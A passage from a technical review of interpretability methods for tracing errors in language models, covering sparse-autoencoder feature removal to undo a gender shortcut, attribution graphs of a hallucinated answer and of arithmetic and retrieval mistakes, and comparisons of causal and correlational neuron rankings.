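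The researchers trained a linear classifier on the ambiguous set without changing the language model. The classifier's input was one layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. For Pythia, they used the layer that worked best on biographies like those in training. For Gemma, many layers did equally well on such biographies, so they picked the one from which the classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. Gemma's starting accuracy is therefore lower than it would have been with a typical layer.

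The circuit had 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most and at the words it made the model more likely to produce. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession.

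They then set those features to zero whenever the model ran. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same ambiguous set with the features still removed. They call the whole procedure SHIFT, short for spurious human-interpretable feature trimming.

### Accuracy before and after

The accuracies below are percentages on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so 50 means gender has no overall influence. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

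| | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
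| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The keyword classifier uses only a biography's similarity to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". In the two rows that use balanced labels, the researchers could pick features or neurons by their measured effect on gender, which SHIFT does not allow. Even with this advantage, removing neurons helped Pythia much less and made Gemma slightly worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for recognising the profession.

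After retraining, both models match a classifier trained on balanced data. Without retraining, Gemma's results are much weaker, and the keyword classifier beats SHIFT by 14 points.

The published figures also make it possible to check whether the removal spared correct answers. On male professors and female nurses, an answer with the right profession also matches the person's gender. On female professors and male nurses, the right profession never matches. If $P$ is the profession accuracy and $G$ the gender accuracy, both in percent, then

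$$\text{accuracy on pairings seen in training} = P + G - 50$$

$$\text{accuracy on reversed pairings} = P - G + 50$$

| | Pythia: seen | Pythia: reversed | Gemma: seen | Gemma: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |

In Pythia, the removal corrected most of the errors on the reversed pairings but lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the biographies that the classifier already handled well. In Gemma, accuracy on those biographies fell by 22 points. The linear classifier had learned its weights with the gender features present, so removing them probably shifted its scores towards one profession, much as silencing unit C shifted the scores of the invented cat classifier. Retraining the classifier restored most of the lost accuracy.

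### What makes the evidence strong

The shortcut was built into the training data, so the researchers didn't have to guess it from a few mistakes. They changed the features they suspected instead of only observing them. Gender doesn't predict profession in the balanced set, so a classifier that still relied on gender would have failed on it. The classifier also hadn't seen any female professors or male nurses, because the ambiguous set contained none.

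Retraining provides a further check on whether the gender features were removed. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the ambiguous set, so the retrained classifier could have relearned the bias if the remaining activations had carried an easily usable gender signal. Its gender accuracy stayed close to 50%. Some gender information may still have survived and gone unused because words about the profession were enough to predict it.

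This is clearly level 3 evidence, and for Pythia it comes close to level 4. The random features are a weak control, though, because setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, and in every Pythia autoencoder fewer than half of the features were active at all in a sample of 512 tokens. A closer comparison would be between removing the 12 Pythia features that the researchers kept and removing 12 of the gender features. Removing the kept features should lower accuracy on female professors and male nurses, while removing the gender features should raise it.

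Retraining also comes close to fixing the problem permanently. However, the language model's weights stay the same, so the autoencoders have to remove the features every time the classifier runs.

### People choose the features

SHIFT depends on people to decide which features are irrelevant. Marks and colleagues say that these judges need to know only what the task is, and don't have to know the unintended clue in advance. But the judges in this experiment were the researchers who had built the gender shortcut. Judges who knew only that the classifier should recognise professions would have made the test fairer.

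We also can't tell how much their judgement contributed. They removed 43 of Gemma's 46 features and do not report trying to remove all 46, which might have worked almost as well. In Pythia they removed 55 of 67, so their judgement could have made more difference. Their selection there did as well as the one made with balanced labels, and better on the worst group.

A feature may also miss some of the cases its name covers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called feature absorption. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest, because the sparsity term tends to make other features respond to them instead. If the same happened to a feature for female pronouns, removing it would leave some of the signal in other features, which a judge might see no reason to remove.

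Another problem is the part of the activations that the autoencoders don't explain, $\epsilon(x)$. For Pythia, it accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the layer. Marks and colleagues include these leftover terms as nodes in the graph, but SHIFT leaves them in place because nobody can interpret them. In the grammar test, removing them from the running total that all layers share severely disrupted the models, so they are not just noise. The low gender accuracy suggests that they carried little of the bias in this case, but they might carry more with another kind of error.

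### Did the removal need a graph?

A feature enters the circuit when its own estimated effect exceeds the threshold. The researchers then judge each feature by the texts that activate it and its effect on the model's output, and set the rejected features to zero. None of these steps uses the edges between features, so a ranked list of features would have led to the same removal. The experiment is good evidence that these features cause the error, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the edges are correct.

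The edges might have helped explain a later result. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reran the Pythia experiment with only some of the features removed. Ten of the 55 features belong to the embedding, the model's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers without using the surrounding words.

| Features removed | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
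|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| The 10 in the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

Removing either group alone gains more than 20 points, but removing both gains only about 27. This is probably because many of the later features get their gender information from the embedding features, so removing either group blocks much of the same information. An edge in the graph is supposed to represent this kind of dependence. One could test the explanation by removing the ten embedding features and checking whether the later ones stop activating.

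### Deleting "she" works as well

The same post raises the more serious objection that the task may be too easy to show that autoencoders are useful. It describes a linear classifier trained on an early layer of Pythia after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Accuracy fell to 86.5% with the layer that Marks and colleagues used. A classifier trained directly on the embeddings of another language model reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a deep network.

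Deleting the words behind the gender features also removes most of the bias, which, if anything, supports the claim that those features caused the errors. But someone who already suspected gender could have deleted a few words without changing anything inside the model.

The task is also an unusually easy test because the biographies contain so many words that reveal the profession. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* used the same collection with other pairs of professions, and had to flip 25% of the training labels to make gender a competitive clue. After the gender features are removed, a retrained classifier can easily use words such as "RN" instead. In a task with no such substitute, removing a shortcut might only leave the classifier guessing.

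### Automated removal in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the basic finding, but automatic removal recovers much less of the lost accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a benchmark called spurious correlation removal, which compares autoencoders. It starts with a linear classifier trained on data in which two properties coincide. Instead of a human judge, it uses a second classifier trained to recognise the unwanted property. It sets the features that most influence this second classifier to zero, then tests the first classifier on balanced data without retraining it. The number of features removed ranges from 5 to 500.

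As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains the score, 1 means that the removal recovers all the accuracy lost to the coincidence, and 0 means that it recovers none. This amounts to

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where the three accuracies are those of the biased classifier after removal, the same classifier before removal, and a classifier trained on balanced data. Applied to the results above, the formula gives SHIFT without retraining a score of $26.6/31.1 \approx 0.86$ for Pythia and $8.3/27.3 \approx 0.30$ for Gemma.

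Benchmark scores for Gemma are in a similar range. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a publicly released autoencoder for one of Gemma's middle layers. It scored 0.174 with 10 features removed and 0.351 with 500. The comparison is rough because SHIFT removes features throughout the model, while the benchmark uses a single autoencoder and includes a second dataset as well as the biographies. Still, both results suggest that in Gemma, removing features without retraining recovers less than half of the lost accuracy.

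Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and the Matryoshka design scored best on spurious correlation removal. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, later concluded that researchers should not use this score to compare autoencoders. With 500 features removed, the same autoencoder's score varied so much across random seeds that two single runs would have to differ by 0.086 to be reliably different, and scores fell as the autoencoders received more training. On artificial data whose true features were known, autoencoders that had recovered those features better tended to score lower when the test removed many features.

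If an autoencoder with less training can remove more of the bias, higher accuracy after removal does not prove that the removed features represent only gender. Chanin's audit is about ranking autoencoders, however, so it does not overturn the biography experiment.

A second SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, gets closer to this question. It removes the features most important for recognising one class, then compares the damage to that class with the damage to others. It tests specificity, like checking that removing gender features doesn't affect the classification of profession. Chanin found this test unreliable too. With 50 features removed, the released Gemma autoencoder scored only 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between seeds. With 500 removed, scores again declined during training.

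*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct confirmation, repeating the biography test on three language models. Its method of choosing features, CircuitLasso, was about as accurate as SHIFT and sometimes slightly better, with gender accuracy near 50%, so the finding does not depend on one way of selecting features. But the test used the same easy biographies. A harder test would separate two properties that no list of words can distinguish. For models that grade answers, the Alignment Forum post suggests separating whether an answer is correct from whether it flatters the user.

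## Attribution graphs of wrong answers in language models

Marks and colleagues removed the gender features from a text classifier without using the edges between them. The edges matter more in an attribution graph of a single answer, because the graph is meant to show step by step how the model arrived at that answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explains in detail how to build such graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, and includes a false answer among its examples. Two other groups later built large numbers of graphs to compare right answers with wrong ones.

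### Replacing part of the model with a transcoder

Most language models are transformers, which contain two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's information separately. As in the vision transformers described earlier, each layer adds its output to a shared running total.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it still requires going through the MLP's neurons, which respond to all their inputs together. The effect of one feature therefore depends on which others are active, so any single number for that effect is an approximation.

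A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP layer. It reads the same input, represents it with a few active features, and uses those features to predict the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

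where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what each of those features adds at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty that Marks and colleagues used grows in proportion to a feature's activation. This one levels off, so it mainly discourages features from being active at all.

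Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the test excluded prompts on which the original was very confident. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

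To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others, and hold them fixed. They also add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, and these additions appear in the graph as error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

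### Edges, influence and pruning

The other nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the model's most likely next tokens. The edge from a node $s$ to a later node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the direct connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the edges that arrive at a feature add up exactly to its input. The feature is active if that sum exceeds a threshold.

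Suppose a feature that makes the model decline to answer has a threshold of 1. It receives 2 from a feature for user questions, 3 from one for unfamiliar names, and −3 from one for known answers. The total is 2, so the feature is active. If the "known answer" feature were 50% more active, its edge would be −4.5 and the total would be 0.5, which is below the threshold, so this feature would no longer make the model decline.

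Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix $M$. The influence of every node on every other is then

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

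where $M$ covers direct edges, $M^2$ covers paths of two edges, and so on. In an invented example, the output "basketball" has an edge of 6 from a basketball feature and −2 from a baseball feature, which gives them influences of 0.75 and 0.25. The basketball feature gets 3 from the token "Jordan" and 1 from an error node, and the baseball feature gets everything from "Jordan". The token's influence is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.81$, and the error node's is $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$. So about a fifth of the explanation starts from something that nobody can interpret.

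The baseball feature counts as influential even though it worked against the answer. When the answer is wrong, some of the most influential nodes may have been pushing towards the correct answer, so an analyst also has to check the signs of the edges.

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence. The default setting typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explanation. In one example, the default left 55 nodes and a stricter setting left 27. The researchers then group nodes with similar roles by hand, so the simple diagrams in their papers depend partly on their judgement.

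A node's layer also doesn't reliably show where an error begins. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder placed them all in layer 1. The cross-layer version is easier to read, but the original model may carry out this computation over several layers.

### Testing a graph on the original model

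Because the graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they then test on the original model. They usually suppress a feature by setting its activation to the negative of its original value, a stronger change than setting it to zero.

In one test, researchers deliberately made Claude 3.5 Haiku get a sum wrong. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path computed the last digit and others estimated the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size estimate was preserved, but the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph identified the right path but not the exact effect of disrupting that path.

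Larger tests gave similar results. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. One layer after a change, the original and replacement models responded fairly similarly (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A long path from a token to a wrong answer is therefore less reliable than a single edge.

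### A false answer about a familiar name

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Inventing facts like this is usually called hallucination. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, the model said it could not name a paper with confidence.

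To find out why the model answered in one case and declined in the other, the researchers first studied two simpler questions, about the sports that Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin" play. The model has no information about Michael Batkin. In the graph for his name, "can't answer" features were active, and they received input from features that respond to almost any question put to the assistant. Declining therefore seems to be the default. For Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

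This suggested an explanation for the false answer. Karpathy's name might activate some of the "known answer" features although the model doesn't know his papers well enough. Several of them were indeed active, but more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers then changed these features in all four cases:

| Question about | Usual response | Change to the "known answer" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
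| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activated | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activated | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Strongly suppressed | Eventually declines |

The changes worked in both directions, and the last one replaced a naturally occurring error with a refusal to answer. This is level 3 evidence that the features affect whether the model answers. It does not explain why the model chose that title, which Lindsey and colleagues consider a plausible guess for someone known for deep learning.

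The case for level 4 is weaker. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes spoiled a correct answer, so this change is not specific to errors. Like silencing unit C in the invented cat classifier, it makes the model more cautious in general. A refusal is also not the right answer to a question about Karpathy's papers, though it is clearly better than a false one.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the graph suggested that it might. Most of the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. If setting the weakly active features to zero was not enough to cause a refusal in the Karpathy case, something else must also have been suppressing it.

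One question about one person cannot establish a systematic error either. But one could test the explanation by asking the model for papers by several hundred researchers and recording how active the "known answer" features are each time. If the explanation is right, these features should be most active before true answers, less active before false ones and least active before refusals. If this pattern held for new names, it would provide level 2 evidence and might also give a useful warning sign of false answers.

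### Causes that the graph can miss

An attribution graph normally contains only active features, which makes it hard to trace errors that occur because a feature was inactive. The Karpathy mistake happened partly because the "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues knew to include these features because they had compared prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. Without a suitable comparison, an analyst would have to guess which of 30 million features should have been active.

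Holding attention patterns fixed can also leave a cause out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow the letter "B", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year. If the model had chosen 1865 instead, the graph might not have shown why. A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

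Error nodes are a particular concern for unusual inputs. When the researchers gave a model a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders probably work worst on text unlike their training data, and a model may well make more mistakes on such text.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases in the paper come from that quarter, and they describe these cases as a biased sample. A developer who graphs a list of wrong answers might therefore find that most of the graphs explain little.

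### Recognising a wrong step from its graph

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) describes free software for building attribution graphs of openly available models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the graphs' edges and lets users set features to new values. It allowed other researchers to build many graphs and look for properties that wrong answers share.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to study mistakes in written reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to work step by step through arithmetic expressions, logical expressions made of "true" and "false", and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection.

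A program and a larger language model checked the steps in the first two sets, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the two agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model alone. They discarded all steps after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation based on a wrong number.

Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, trains a separate transcoder for each MLP layer and builds a graph for every step. It reduces each graph to a list of statistics of three kinds:

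- global statistics, such as the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token
- node statistics, such as the average activation and influence of the features, and how many are active in each layer
- topological statistics, such as the density of the graph and the length of its paths

A small classifier then learns to tell wrong steps from correct ones. Zhao and colleagues measure its success by AUROC, which is the AUC used in earlier sections, expressed as a percentage. A classifier that always ranks wrong steps above correct ones scores 100, and guessing scores 50.

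| Test set | Best other method | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.81 | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 |
| GSM8K | 62.55 | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 |

On arithmetic, the classifier scored 92.47, compared with 76.45 for the next best method. Its lead was smaller on GSM8K, where it scored 70.17 compared with 62.55. Because the test steps were not in the training data, this is level 2 evidence that the graphs contain information about errors.

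Even on arithmetic, the method would be hard to use as an error alarm. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or about 120 in 10,000. A setting that catches 114 of those 120 also flags 37.09% of the correct steps. That is about 3,660 false alarms, or about 32 for every mistake it finds. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend the method for everyday checking, because building a graph for every step takes too much computation.

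### Does the classifier recognise errors or something else?

A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, worse than the best other method, although GSM8K also involves arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different tasks. That may be right, since many GSM8K mistakes presumably come from misreading the problem rather than miscalculating. But the classifier would also do poorly on GSM8K if it had learned some incidental property of the arithmetic dataset.

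Difficulty is one such property. Llama solved 94.83% of the arithmetic problems with three operations but only 52.8% of those with ten, so a classifier could do fairly well just by recognising long expressions. The researchers therefore tested problems with five, seven and ten operations separately, and their method still outperformed the others each time.

A classifier's score could also depend on the kind of step. In GSM8K, opening remarks such as "Let's solve this step by step" count as correct steps. Suppose a fifth of the correct steps are remarks like this, and a classifier recognises all of them but guesses on the rest. Its AUROC would be $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 50 = 60$, even though it cannot tell wrong calculations from correct ones. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because probes trained on the model's activations could have used the same clue and reached only about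 56. Comparing wrong calculations only with correct calculations would show whether the classifier can detect mistakes without this clue.

The choice of baseline also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The best other method on arithmetic and GSM8K computes a single number from the model's output scores and isn't trained on labelled steps, so some of the gap may come from the labelled examples rather than the graph. The probes also had labelled examples and scored only about 54 on arithmetic, but they used activations averaged over a whole step, which may have obscured useful information.

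How much does the graph itself contribute? Zhao and colleagues left out each kind of statistic in turn on the arithmetic problems:

| Statistics used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All three kinds | 92.47 |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 |

Leaving out the topological statistics, which describe the shape of the graph, reduced the classifier's performance the least. The features' activity and influence mattered more. Influence depends on the graph's edges, so the graph isn't superfluous, but a list of active features and their strengths might do nearly as well. Zhao and colleagues do not report a classifier that uses only such a list.

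The timing of the graph is a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues describe the graph as a trace of the computation behind a step, but they build it at the step's last token, when the model has already written the mistake and is predicting what comes next. The graph therefore partly reflects how the model processes its own wrong statement.

Building the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had made the mistake, lowered the AUROC from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on logic, and hardly changed it on GSM8K. These earlier graphs are arguably better evidence, since they can't contain a reaction to the error. They show that the model's state differs before many mistakes, though the difference might reflect the difficulty of the problem more than a fault already under way. Neither these graphs nor the later ones trace the token where the model goes wrong.

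### Two corrected sums

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct individual mistakes. In one case, Llama had to evaluate

$$7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$$

The model correctly began with 5 + 9 = 14. It should then have added 7 to get 21 and multiplied by 7 to get 147. Instead, it multiplied first, getting 7 × 14 = 98, and then added 7 to get 105.

The classifier flagged the second step, and the most important statistics showed an unusually high activation late in the network. The researchers traced this to last-layer feature 91814, which they associate with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The second step became 14 + 7 = 21, and the model reached the correct answer, 147.

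The other case was $-(5 + (4 \times 9))$. The model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. This time the researchers suspected that a signal for multiplication was too weak. When they amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41, the correct answer.

Both repairs are interventions on natural errors, which few studies of error graphs attempt, and both reach level 3 for the features concerned. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the structural signatures their method finds are "causally implicated in errors", but the two repairs don't support that broader claim very well.

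Part of the problem is the feature's position in the network. In the first sum, the model's written solution changed from "Multiply 7 by the result" to "Add 7 to the result". A multiplication feature in the last layer may do little more than raise the score of the word "Multiply". If so, setting it to zero would make the model write the next most likely word, without affecting whatever made it misread the brackets. The silent "5" neurons in the digit classifier posed the same problem, because they were only one step from the output.

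The researchers also knew the right answer in both cases. They weakened multiplication when the model should have added, and strengthened it when the model should have multiplied. Someone who knows the right answer could probably correct many wrong steps by finding a late feature that favours the right word. Someone who doesn't know it would have no obvious way to choose whether to weaken or strengthen a feature.

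The repairs also did not directly change the properties that the classifier mainly measures, which are summaries of a whole graph, such as average influence and density. The researchers changed one feature and do not report whether the rest of the graph became more like that of a correct step. One feature may well affect the answer while most of the statistics accompany the error without causing it.

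Zhao and colleagues call the repairs exploratory and say they are not a general solution. They give no success rate, so we don't know how many other attempts failed, and they report no comparison with other features. They had enough data for a much larger test, since 1.2% of the 155,434 arithmetic steps, or nearly 1,900, were wrong. They could have set a rule in advance for choosing which feature to change, applied it to several hundred of these mistakes, and counted how many it corrected. Applying the same rule to correct steps would show how many right answers it spoils. In the example above, it would also be useful to know whether feature 91814 stayed at zero during the third step, where the model did need to multiply.

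### Wrong answers despite the right documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents before answering and give the language model the passages they find. The model can answer wrongly even when the passages contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to look for the reason.

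They tested LLaMA-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers. Another language model judged which answers were right. They then added up the connections between features token by token, so the nodes of the final graph are tokens. This makes the graphs easier to compare across questions, but the graphs no longer identify the features responsible.

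In all three sets, the graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections. The graphs of wrong answers were shallower and more fragmented, and a single token often dominated them, as measured by the highest PageRank. On the MuSiQue questions, wrong answers relied more on the early layers and correct ones more on layers 8 to 18. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model combines the evidence properly when it is right and relies on superficial matches when it is wrong. They saw similar differences in a second model, Qwen-3 8B.

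These differences are associations, and some of the measures overlap. If a graph has $|V|$ nodes, its density follows directly from its average degree:

$$\mathrm{density} = \frac{\text{average degree}}{2(|V| - 1)}$$

A graph with an average degree of 10 has a density of 0.05 if it has 101 nodes and 0.025 if it has 201. Average degree and density are therefore not separate pieces of evidence, and a longer answer can change the density even if the model uses its sources in the same way. Path length and PageRank probably depend on graph size too. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't remove this problem. That would require comparing answers of similar length to equally difficult questions, which Guo and colleagues do not report doing.

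One of the measures is also ambiguous. The paper defines a "branch" as two nodes that point to the same third node, which means information is coming together, but later interprets a high number of branches as a sign that information is spreading out.

The graphs helped to predict errors. Guo and colleagues trained a neural network on half of the graphs and tested it on the other half. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking LLaMA whether its answer was correct. This is level 2 evidence, although it again compares a trained classifier with a method that had no labelled examples. A classifier given only the lengths of the question and answer would have been a useful further comparison.

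### Turning up attention to the question

Guo and colleagues used 667 questions based on MuSiQue, with passages that mixed helpful and distracting information. They divided the tokens into groups and measured how much attribution passed within and between the groups. More attribution stayed within the question when the model was right, especially in layers 0 to 7, while more passed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text when the model was wrong. The researchers took this to mean that, when it was wrong, the model had started using the passages before it had properly processed the question.

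They then tried to correct this by changing the attention patterns while the model ran:

- In the lower layers, they multiplied attention between question tokens by 1.5.
- In the same layers, they halved attention to the retrieved passages.
- In the higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5.

Suppose a token near the end of the question gives 0.4 of its attention to the question and 0.6 to the passages. The first two changes turn these values into 0.6 and 0.3, so the question's share rises from 40% to 67%. The third change presumably increases the attention that generated tokens give to the question. The paper describes it as attention from question tokens to generated tokens, but in LLaMA a token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens.

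Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. One question was which character Tim McGraw played in the film *Country Strong*. The model originally gave the singer's own name, and after the change it gave the character's name, James Canter.

The 34 answers are a net gain, so the change may also have caused new errors. For example, it could have corrected 67 wrong answers and made 33 correct ones wrong. Guo and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the change left correct answers intact.

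They also used the same 667 questions to diagnose the problem and test the remedy. This is less serious than testing a classifier on its own training data, because they chose only three multipliers and the layers to apply them to. But they don't explain how they chose the values 1.5 and 0.5. If they tried several values on these questions and kept the best, the gain on new questions could be smaller.

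The study also includes no control reweightings, comparing only the full set of changes with no change. Applying the same multipliers in other layers would test whether the timing matters, as the diagnosis claims. Increasing attention to the question without reducing attention to the passages would help separate the effects of the first two changes. Repeating the question after the passages might also help the model keep attending to the question, and would be a much simpler comparison because it requires no access to the model's internals.

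Even with these controls, the link between the graph and the repair would be loose. The changes apply to every question token and every passage, regardless of the graph for that question. They also alter the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed and so cannot explain. The experiment therefore gives level 3 evidence that attention to the question affects accuracy, but it does not show that the nodes in the graph caused any of the wrong answers. A test of that would use each question's graph to choose tokens, change the attention to only those tokens, and compare the result with the same change to an equal number of other tokens from the same passages.

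## How far interventions separate causes from correlates

The corrections to Llama's sums and to its answers about retrieved documents had no matched controls. Several studies from 2026 compare suspected parts of a model with other parts, but most concern how models reach answers in general, whether right or wrong. They are therefore better evidence about how far to trust interventions than about what causes any particular error.

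### Two rankings of the same neurons

Researchers could skip interventions if the neurons that best predict a label were also the ones that most affect the output. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared these two sets of neurons in five language models. Each model read a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, and had to copy out one of them. In this study, a "neuron" is one number in the output of an attention head, and each attention layer has several heads working in parallel.

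The researchers first found between one and nine heads per model whose removal harmed this task more than unrelated ones. They then ranked the neurons inside those heads in two ways. The causal ranking uses the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when a neuron is set to zero. The correlational ranking uses information gain,

$$\mathrm{IG} = H(Y) - \sum_b P(B=b)\,H(Y \mid B=b)$$

where $Y$ records whether a prompt asks for network information, $B$ is the range (one of eight) that contains the neuron's activation, and $H$ measures uncertainty. If half the prompts are of each kind, a neuron that separates them perfectly scores 1 bit, and one that behaves the same on both scores 0.

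| Model | Heads examined | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUC of the top causal neuron | AUC of the single neuron on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

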